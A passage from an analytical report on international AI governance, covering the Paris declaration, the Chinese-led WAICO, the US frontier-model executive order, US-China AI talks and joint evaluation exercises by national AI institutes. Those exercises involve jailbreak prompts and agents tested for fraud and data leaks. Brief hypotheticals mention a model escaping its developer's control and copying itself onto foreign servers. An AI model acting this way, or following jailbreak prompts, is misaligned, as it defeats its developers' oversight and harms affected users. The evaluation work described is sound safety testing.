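A government or company that breaks a promise made in a declaration loses little except reputation. CeSIA also complained that the Paris text lacked shared limits on risk, which would remain a problem even if the text were binding. A developer could test a model, find that it was good at attacking power grids, disclose this and release it anyway, without clearly breaking any of its Paris promises. The only likely obstacle would be the general promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which would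 help only if an authority had adopted a suitable standard. It is also unclear which country's authority would count for an American company, because the United States did not sign.

The record of voluntary access is mixed too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. The two consider this arrangement to be under threat. When Burnham presented his principles, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some laboratories had told him privately that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it gives evaluators no right to see or publish anything.

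Britain also has to settle its own position. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Other states may reasonably wait to see whether Britain makes its recommendations mandatory at home.

Supporters of the gradual route can reply that declarations are only the first step. Later work produces test methods, reporting formats and contacts between officials, which governments can draw on when they write binding law. The ozone agreements grew in a similar way, although they started from a treaty rather than a declaration. A stronger reply is that the realistic alternative, for now, is no agreement. Even Scher and colleagues would begin with a joint declaration.

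This answers the complaint about legal force better than the problem of time. Burnham wants a compact by the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, although he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that his timetable could shift dramatically. Ratifying a treaty afterwards could take years, as the Council of Europe's convention shows. If the directors of the AI Security Institute are right about the pace of development, AI systems might outgrow the tests before governments finish agreeing on them. Delay is also a problem for treaty supporters, since a cap would require the same governments to agree to far more, and sooner.

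Governments could make the gradual route much stronger by deciding before a test which results would require a developer to pause. A small group of governments could write such limits into national law without waiting for the G20. The "capability thresholds" in the Call are an obvious place to start, but the only consequence it specifies is that states would meet.

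## The case for putting access and development first

A government with few AI specialists and an unreliable electricity supply may reasonably regard frontier safety tests as a problem for other countries. It is more likely to worry about whether its clinics and schools can use AI, who will set the terms, and whether it will have a say in the rules. People who put access first think an international agreement should correct this inequality in access and influence before anything else. Some also fear that an agreement centred on safety limits would make it permanent.

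Few people dispute that the inequality exists. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States and China dominate AI computing power, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) argued that no governance framework is credible unless it addresses this imbalance, and said that three economies produce over three-quarters of AI patents. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily complained in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries are badly under-represented where governments make the rules.

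### How safety rules could entrench the leaders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues illustrates the fear. Its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would spare existing models, and the leading ones are nearly all American or Chinese. If Indonesia later wanted to train a model of the same size on its own languages, it would have to break the treaty or persuade Washington and Beijing to amend it. It could adapt an existing model within the draft's lower ceiling for further training, but it would depend on whatever the original developer had released. Staying out of the treaty would not help much, because the draft discourages parties from selling AI chips to outsiders. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly complain that it recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other parties to build nuclear weapons.

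Testing rules can also favour large companies, because an audit or a safety case costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million, a company spending $1 billion on a model would hardly notice, while one spending $10 million might give up. The minority of governments that have AI safety institutes would presumably write the tests.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Compute thresholds exempt small developers. Even under the Scher draft, a university in Nairobi could train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission. A limit set at the frontier would also restrain the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Without a limit, the companies that own most of the chips would probably keep pulling ahead. The Scher draft is hard on latecomers because its limit is below what the leaders already have. The conditional treaty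 that Scholefield and colleagues propose would have less of this problem because it would stop a project only after a bad finding. Countries without an institute would still have to trust other people's findings.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation around the access argument. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Before then, no country had formally announced that it would join, Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

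The original signatories include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and population, although China accounts for much of that population. The United States, Japan, India, Nigeria and all EU member states are missing from SESEC's list.

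Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. The agreement's four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, to create a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the gap in access, and to address risks collectively while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, encouraging open-source development, and capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they lack.

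Magliveras does not include testing in his list of functions. The closest is the general task of coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards, which could one day include a common test. Nothing in his account would require a developer to have a model tested or a member state to check one before using it.

A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present, and the Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. Magliveras gives the number as 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.

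WAICO members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra class for the least developed. The Council may also consider a country's level of development. WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects, and it can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. Magliveras mentions no guaranteed sum for poorer members, so how much help they get will depend on later budgets and how much China chooses to give.

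The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China approved it first, on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision by the NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia published its acceptance on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). These appear to be the only approvals so far, in which case WAICO needs one more before it legally exists.

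Even so, it has moved much faster than the Council of Europe's convention. But the low bar means WAICO could start work with only three members. Two of them could then hold a meeting and take a decision, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. Magliveras warns that this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. It would matter less if most signatories ratified quickly, but nothing obliges them to.

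### What developing countries ask for at the UN

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva drew delegations from 163 countries, far more than have joined WAICO. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* highlights countries' demand for the "capacity to develop, shape and govern AI" as well as access to it. A government that only buys subscriptions to a foreign chatbot has access, but it can't correct the chatbot's mistakes in local languages or keep the service running if the supplier withdraws it.

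Nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc, made a joint declaration on AI, which appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Their leaders invoked "equality, consultation, respect for diverse civilizations, and pursuit of common development". This language is closer to WAICO's than to the Paris Declaration's, as expected, since all nine have signed up to WAICO. The bloc does not represent developing countries at the UN, and the nine include Russia and China. India, a member of the bloc since 2017, is absent from both the declaration and SESEC's list of WAICO members.

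Some of the more specific requests come from outside government. In a submission to the Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international digital rights coalition, asked for "dedicated financial resources" for capacity-building in the Global Majority (the countries where most of the world's people live) and for mechanisms to hold governments and companies to their commitments. After the meeting, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* pointed out that both the harms and the benefits of AI are unevenly distributed between North and South, which means a country can lack both access to AI and protection from it.

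In Geneva, Guterres also called for locked-in access for developing countries. It is uncertain how far the Dialogue can deliver this. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some experts saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session.

### The consultation before Geneva

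The UN collected views for six months before the Dialogue and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society organisations, ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Supporters of the access argument can fairly cite this as evidence that governments' priorities differ from those of the researchers and campaigners who dominate much of the discussion of AI risk. It also helps predict what diplomats will ask for in 2027.

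But the form asked respondents to select at most four themes from a list, according to the copy in a submission by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Respondents may not have ranked their choices, so the reported ranking is presumably a count of how many chose each theme. Suppose that 100 governments replied, 85 chose capacity-building and 80 chose safety. Capacity-building would come first, yet at least 65 governments would have chosen both. Such a count can't show which theme a government would give up if it had to choose.

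The question was also about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A safety research group would naturally choose safety because it works on safety, and a ministry that needs computers would choose capacity-building. The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", is broad enough to cover fraud and faulty medical software as well as loss of control, so respondents who chose it did not necessarily support limits on frontier models.

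The United Nations issued an open invitation, so the respondents selected themselves and may not represent anyone else. Most of the 1,500 submissions probably came from bodies other than member states, since the UN has only 193 of them. Because most member states are developing countries, the result among governments could simply reflect that majority. It does not show that rich governments put capacity-building first, or that people in poorer countries care less about safety than people elsewhere.

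### Whose interests would WAICO serve?

Magliveras describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed it, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. If WAICO matches a ministry in Laos with a supplier, the supplier will often be Chinese. The ministry's staff will then train on Chinese systems, and Chinese technical standards will be the easiest to adopt. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or Chinese-led standards in practice.

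The US State Department has warned about the export of "techno-authoritarian governance". WAICO's restriction to civilian AI would do little to prevent this, because police can use facial recognition against protesters without any military involvement. CGTN dismissed the warning as a reflex and described WAICO as structurally open, citing voting rights for companies. But CGTN was writing a year before the signing, and according to Magliveras, the final agreement gives votes only to member states.

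WAICO's defenders can make a stronger argument from its voting rules. China has no veto in the Council, while under the Scher draft the United States and China would each have one. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. These rules limit China's formal power, but they do less to limit the influence it gains by paying for projects and supplying the technology. A government that has moved its tax records onto a Chinese company's servers could leave WAICO and still depend on the company.

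Another answer is that developing countries can deal with both sides. The United States leads its own initiative, Pax Silica, on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI that favours growth. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Larger countries can probably bargain this way more easily than very small ones, which may need guarantees written into an agreement.

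### Access without testing

Wider access also lets more people misuse a dangerous model. A more ordinary danger is that a hospital adopts a system nobody has tested in its patients' language. Countries with no institute of their own are the least able to notice faults in such systems, so an organisation that supplied AI without testing it could do the most harm to the people it meant to help.

Supporters of WAICO can reply that capacity-building may include training people to test models, and that the agreement makes safe AI one of its purposes, although neither requires a member to test anything. China has also shown some interest in shared testing outside WAICO. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources.

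Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, complicate both sides of the argument. If published models already have dangerous capabilities, an access agreement adds little to the risk of misuse. This point applies only to models that are already public, and it does not help the hospital. Opponents of a new access organisation can also argue that open-weight models already give poorer countries what WAICO promises, free of charge and without joining anything.

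Downloading a model is much easier than running it, however. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* appeared alongside news of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 H100 chips to hold them in memory. At 2025 prices those chips would cost over $500,000, excluding electricity and engineers. That is also slightly more than the 16 chips people could own without registration under the Scher draft. Smaller open models need far less, and local developers can adapt them without asking permission. Open weights therefore give real access to a university or company with some money and skill, but little to a rural clinic with neither.

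Governments could also combine access with testing. Kenya and South Africa have signed both the WAICO agreement and September's Call for Control, which demands mandatory testing, so they evidently consider the two compatible. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework with annexes covering, among other things, a common way to evaluate frontier models and fairer access to AI. Negotiators would still have to decide which comes first. Poorer countries have little reason to accept testing rules in return for a promise of later help, and richer ones may not want to pay until the rules are in place.

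## The case against a multinational treaty

Some people who accept that frontier models can be dangerous still think a multinational treaty would be the wrong response. They expect it to slow the countries that comply without stopping the others. They also expect it to be out of date by the time it takes effect, and to give power to officials who know less about AI than the people they supervise.

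The US government is the most important sceptic, because so many of the leading developers are American. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. President Trump spoke about AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, then added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust" in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Someone who opposes only globalist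 regulation could still accept strict rules at home.

### Why sceptics expect a treaty to fail

The Biological Weapons Convention is a good precedent for the sceptics. The United States had already given up offensive biological weapons when the convention took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union ratified it too, but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. The convention had no inspectors to detect the programme.

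Cheating on an AI treaty could quickly give a country the lead. Suppose a treaty stopped American companies for a year while a Chinese developer nine months behind carried on in secret at its old pace. It would catch up after nine months and be three months ahead when the pause ended. Gan's model suggests that catching up would take longer, but a long enough pause would still put the secret project ahead. This is an argument against a treaty that nobody can check, since the honest side would lose little if inspectors could detect the project early.

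Compliance with an AI treaty would be difficult to check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to establish that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. Often no level of access satisfies both conditions. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply similar reasoning to civilian technology, and expect agreements to be hardest where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI fits both descriptions. The same chips can train a customer service chatbot or a model that plans cyberattacks, and an inspector in a data centre might see both.

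The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by limiting the amount of computing, whatever its purpose, so an inspector would not have to decide whether a training run was military. But the draft also requires developers to disclose their code and data for medium-sized runs, which the United States and China would be reluctant to show each other.

Treaties generally have a poor record. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* and found that only agreements on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help in other areas. This evidence counts more against a weakly enforced treaty than a strictly enforced one, although states are less likely to sign a strict one.

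A treaty can quickly fall behind the technology, as the outdated clause in the 2023 compute cap shows. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) warns that a single international body could be slow and brittle, though it also sees advantages in efficiency and political power. Negotiators could let a technical body revise the numbers without a formal amendment, as the Scher draft partly does, but that would give the body more power and make its competence more important.

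Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an international regulator would have to hire from the same small group. Diplomats also have to balance nationalities when they fill posts, which narrows the choice further.

This objection seems weaker than the others. Britain's AI Security Institute became a respected tester within three years, so a government can acquire expertise if it pays for it and developers grant access. An international body could also rely on national institutes to do the testing. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the difficulty to competition between states and international institutions that already function poorly. They would rather strengthen and coordinate existing bodies than create a powerful new one.

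### What the United States does instead

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* points out that both the May draft and the final order explicitly rule out such a requirement. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30.

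Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they get early access partly so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

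The order's advantages over a treaty are speed and expertise. The NSA's director can change the threshold without asking another country, and the agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks. But developers can decline to take part, the 30-day period is a maximum rather than a minimum, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release after a bad result. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall outside the scheme. Because the tests are classified, a regulator in Nairobi would presumably learn nothing from them.

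Washington evidently does not object to all government control over AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

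The order is also meant to make attacks less damaging. It creates a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software flaws and distribute repairs, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Stronger defences have an advantage over a treaty because they help whether or not China complies. But they do little about a model that resists its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

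The third part of the American approach is to restrict what rivals can buy. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The measures targeted companies in several countries that rent such chips and servers remotely to Chinese customers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but it needs other suppliers to cooperate, or Chinese buyers will go to them.

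### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the American answer to that problem. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for minerals, chips, energy and AI data centres, and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". Officials from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia attended the first summit. Several of these countries control a part of the industry that is hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

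The group shows that Washington will work with many countries at once when the purpose is to build and protect an industry. It asks members to coordinate investment and security, but not to accept a common safety test or slow their own developers. A government can therefore join without upsetting its AI companies, and it may gain investment and better access to chips.

Pax Silica could not fully replace a safety treaty because, although it may slow China, it cannot make American models safer. Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, and if they succeeded, the group would lose much of its influence over them.

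Treaty supporters might still find Pax Silica useful. The Scher draft depends on tracking AI chips and withholding them from states that don't join, which would require many of the same suppliers to cooperate. But the draft would have China help run the system, while Pax Silica treats China as the competitor.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American position allows for direct talks with China, which began before Trump returned to office. The two countries held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as badly matched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political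 and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology.

Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by mid-2026. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration.

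Trump and Xi restarted the process at their Beijing summit in May 2026 by agreeing to launch talks between their governments on AI governance. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) pointed out before the next meeting that they had signed nothing on guardrails. Expectations for September were low. One analyst in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

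The more practical idea was a channel for reporting AI incidents. In an article in ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that the American and Chinese governments both wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. For instance, if an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from an American data centre, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not ordered the attack.

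American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments then published similar statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China said it would take place in November.

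The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's term for AI as a whole, so the "SI Dialogue" is not specifically about machines smarter than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

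Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the day of Trump's APEC speech against regulation. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Such guardrails could range from a ban on certain experiments to a promise to answer each other's calls.

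China's official account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or a second round of the AI dialogue.

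The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC another version, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

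The firmest official commitments are therefore still the ones made in September, to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel. The published wording does not define an incident, name the officials who would take calls, or set a date for the channel to open. There is no public evidence that the channel is operating.

### How each side reads the talks

Supporters of a treaty can point out that an administration hostile to global rules still felt a need to discuss AI risks with its main rival. The order of events also resembles the staged approach Scher and colleagues propose. Officials who learned to report incidents to each other might later find it easier to report large training runs.

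Sceptics can argue that the same talks make a treaty unnecessary, because two governments identified a shared danger and agreed to discuss it without waiting for parliaments or for more than 190 other states. A hotline needs little verification because each side benefits from preventing a misunderstanding, whereas each side could gain by cheating on a limit on training. A successful hotline would therefore be little evidence that such a limit could work.

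Both readings are consistent with events so far, but the sceptics' reading fits Trump's statements better. He has consistently opposed regulation that would hold American companies back. An incident channel would not do that, but "minimum guardrails" might, depending on how he and Xi define the phrase.

The sceptics have more trouble explaining how informal arrangements would last. The Geneva dialogue ended when American voters changed their government, and the new dialogue depends heavily on two leaders getting on well. A treaty would give officials a legal duty to continue, although it would not guarantee that they did. The United States, for example, left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after giving six months' notice.

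An arrangement between two countries also leaves out every other country. If an American model escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto servers in Singapore, Washington might alert Beijing within the hour through a working channel, but the arrangement commits neither government to telling Singapore.

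## Can countries agree on what a safety test shows?

Singapore could learn about an American model by testing it or, much more cheaply, by reading another country's test results. But a score from a test in London is useful to officials in Singapore or Nairobi only if they know what the test measured and could expect a similar result if they ran it themselves.

The Network has worked on this since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US government rejects global governance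 of AI, but its officials take part, probably because agreeing on how to measure a model does not oblige anyone to act on the result. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would use the discussions to advocate for "U.S. interests" as well as rigorous measurement.

### What a shared test needs

To get comparable results, two institutes need to use the same tasks, or tasks drawn in the same way from one pool. They also need to have equivalent access to the model, give it the same tools and instructions, agree on how to score the results and state a margin of error. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on these requirements, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

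Even getting the same model to test can be difficult. Companies that host a model may compress its weights or limit the length of its inputs, so two copies can differ substantially in ability. An institute that tests with the safeguards off will get different results from one that tests the public version. Scores also tend to rise when a model has longer to reason before answering.

Giving every model the same prompt is not always fair, because a prompt that works well for one model may confuse another. A test with a poor prompt also shows little about what a determined criminal could get the model to do. The Network therefore wants every comparison to use the same scoring, but lets prompts vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Evaluators look for good prompts and settings by trial and error, a process called capability elicitation. They should do this on one set of tasks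 and take the reported score from a separate, unseen set, typically 20–30% of the total. Institutes would also have to agree on how long to search, since a team that spends a month on prompts will probably get more out of a model than one that spends a day.

Scoring rules can change a result even more. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one attempt in five. An institute that averages its attempts reports 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success as a break-in reports about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

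The guidance leaves out most of the tests that an international agreement would need. It covers automated tests, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, of how much it helps people carry out a task, and of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks), as well as the interpretation of results. Members agree on some general principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. But the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed several unsettled questions in February 2026, including how to test whole systems rather than models alone. Members planned to give particular attention to agents after their July meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*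 (2026).

### What the joint exercises found

The Network has published three joint exercises, all meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge the models.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, November 2024** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual test only |
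| **Second, February 2025** | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; Britain for cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests, cybersecurity | 10 for harmful requests |
| **Third, 2025** | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for cybersecurity | Behaviour and abilities of agents | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

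In a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same model the same mathematics test and got scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. After exchanging code and logs, the institutes found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and set different limits on the length of its answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The institutes might never have found the error if they had shared only their scores.

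The British, Singaporean and American teams scored the model at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100 on reading comprehension. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. Neither approach was wrong, but if a treaty had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test. The treaty would have to specify both the limit and how much effort testers should put into drawing out the model's abilities.

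In the second exercise, institutes translated or checked over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, along with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy. At least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time when given jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili.

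A third model marked the answers, and people then checked its marks. They disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often because the model had passed an answer that began with a warning but went on to give harmful advice.

Differences in national law also complicated the marking. Some prompts tested whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, including copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In Britain, where protection lasts for 70 years after the author's death, it runs until the end of 2035, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could be unacceptable in Britain. Tests on biological weapons should have less of this problem, because nearly all countries ban such weapons.

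Britain also tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks, including 130,000 runs on a French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these tests, but reports that using the same software and agreeing on prompts beforehand made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

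*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed about 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, as did some technical errors, so a regulator who saw only the 23% could not tell whether the agent was dangerous or merely incompetent. Marking was also harder. Human reviewers disagreed with one judging model on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23–41%.

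In the cybersecurity tests, institutes changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly worsened the performance of only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but the summary in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists it as Model F. Someone presumably swapped the labels. An official who relied on the wrong version would adjust the settings for the wrong model.

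In a separate exercise published in June 2026, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes each built their own test software for the same 12 tasks, such as processing a refund without revealing private data. They used the same three agents, marking criteria and judging model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the six tasks designed in Singapore, Model B finished the work correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's software but only 21 of 60 in South Korea's.

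Both institutes found that Model B almost never leaked anything in those six tasks, but they disagreed about how often it completed them. It ranked first of the three models for fully correct runs in Singapore's software and last in South Korea's. The institutes had simulated the user differently, used different versions of some tools and set different limits on run length, any of which could have contributed. On the six tasks designed in South Korea, however, the combined results nearly matched, at 36% and 32% for Model B and within two points for the other models.

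### Telling a real difference from chance

Some disagreements between institutes are only chance. Suppose two institutes each draw 200 tasks separately from the same large pool. A model passes 60% of the tasks at the first institute and 68% at the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the exercise with new tasks, is:

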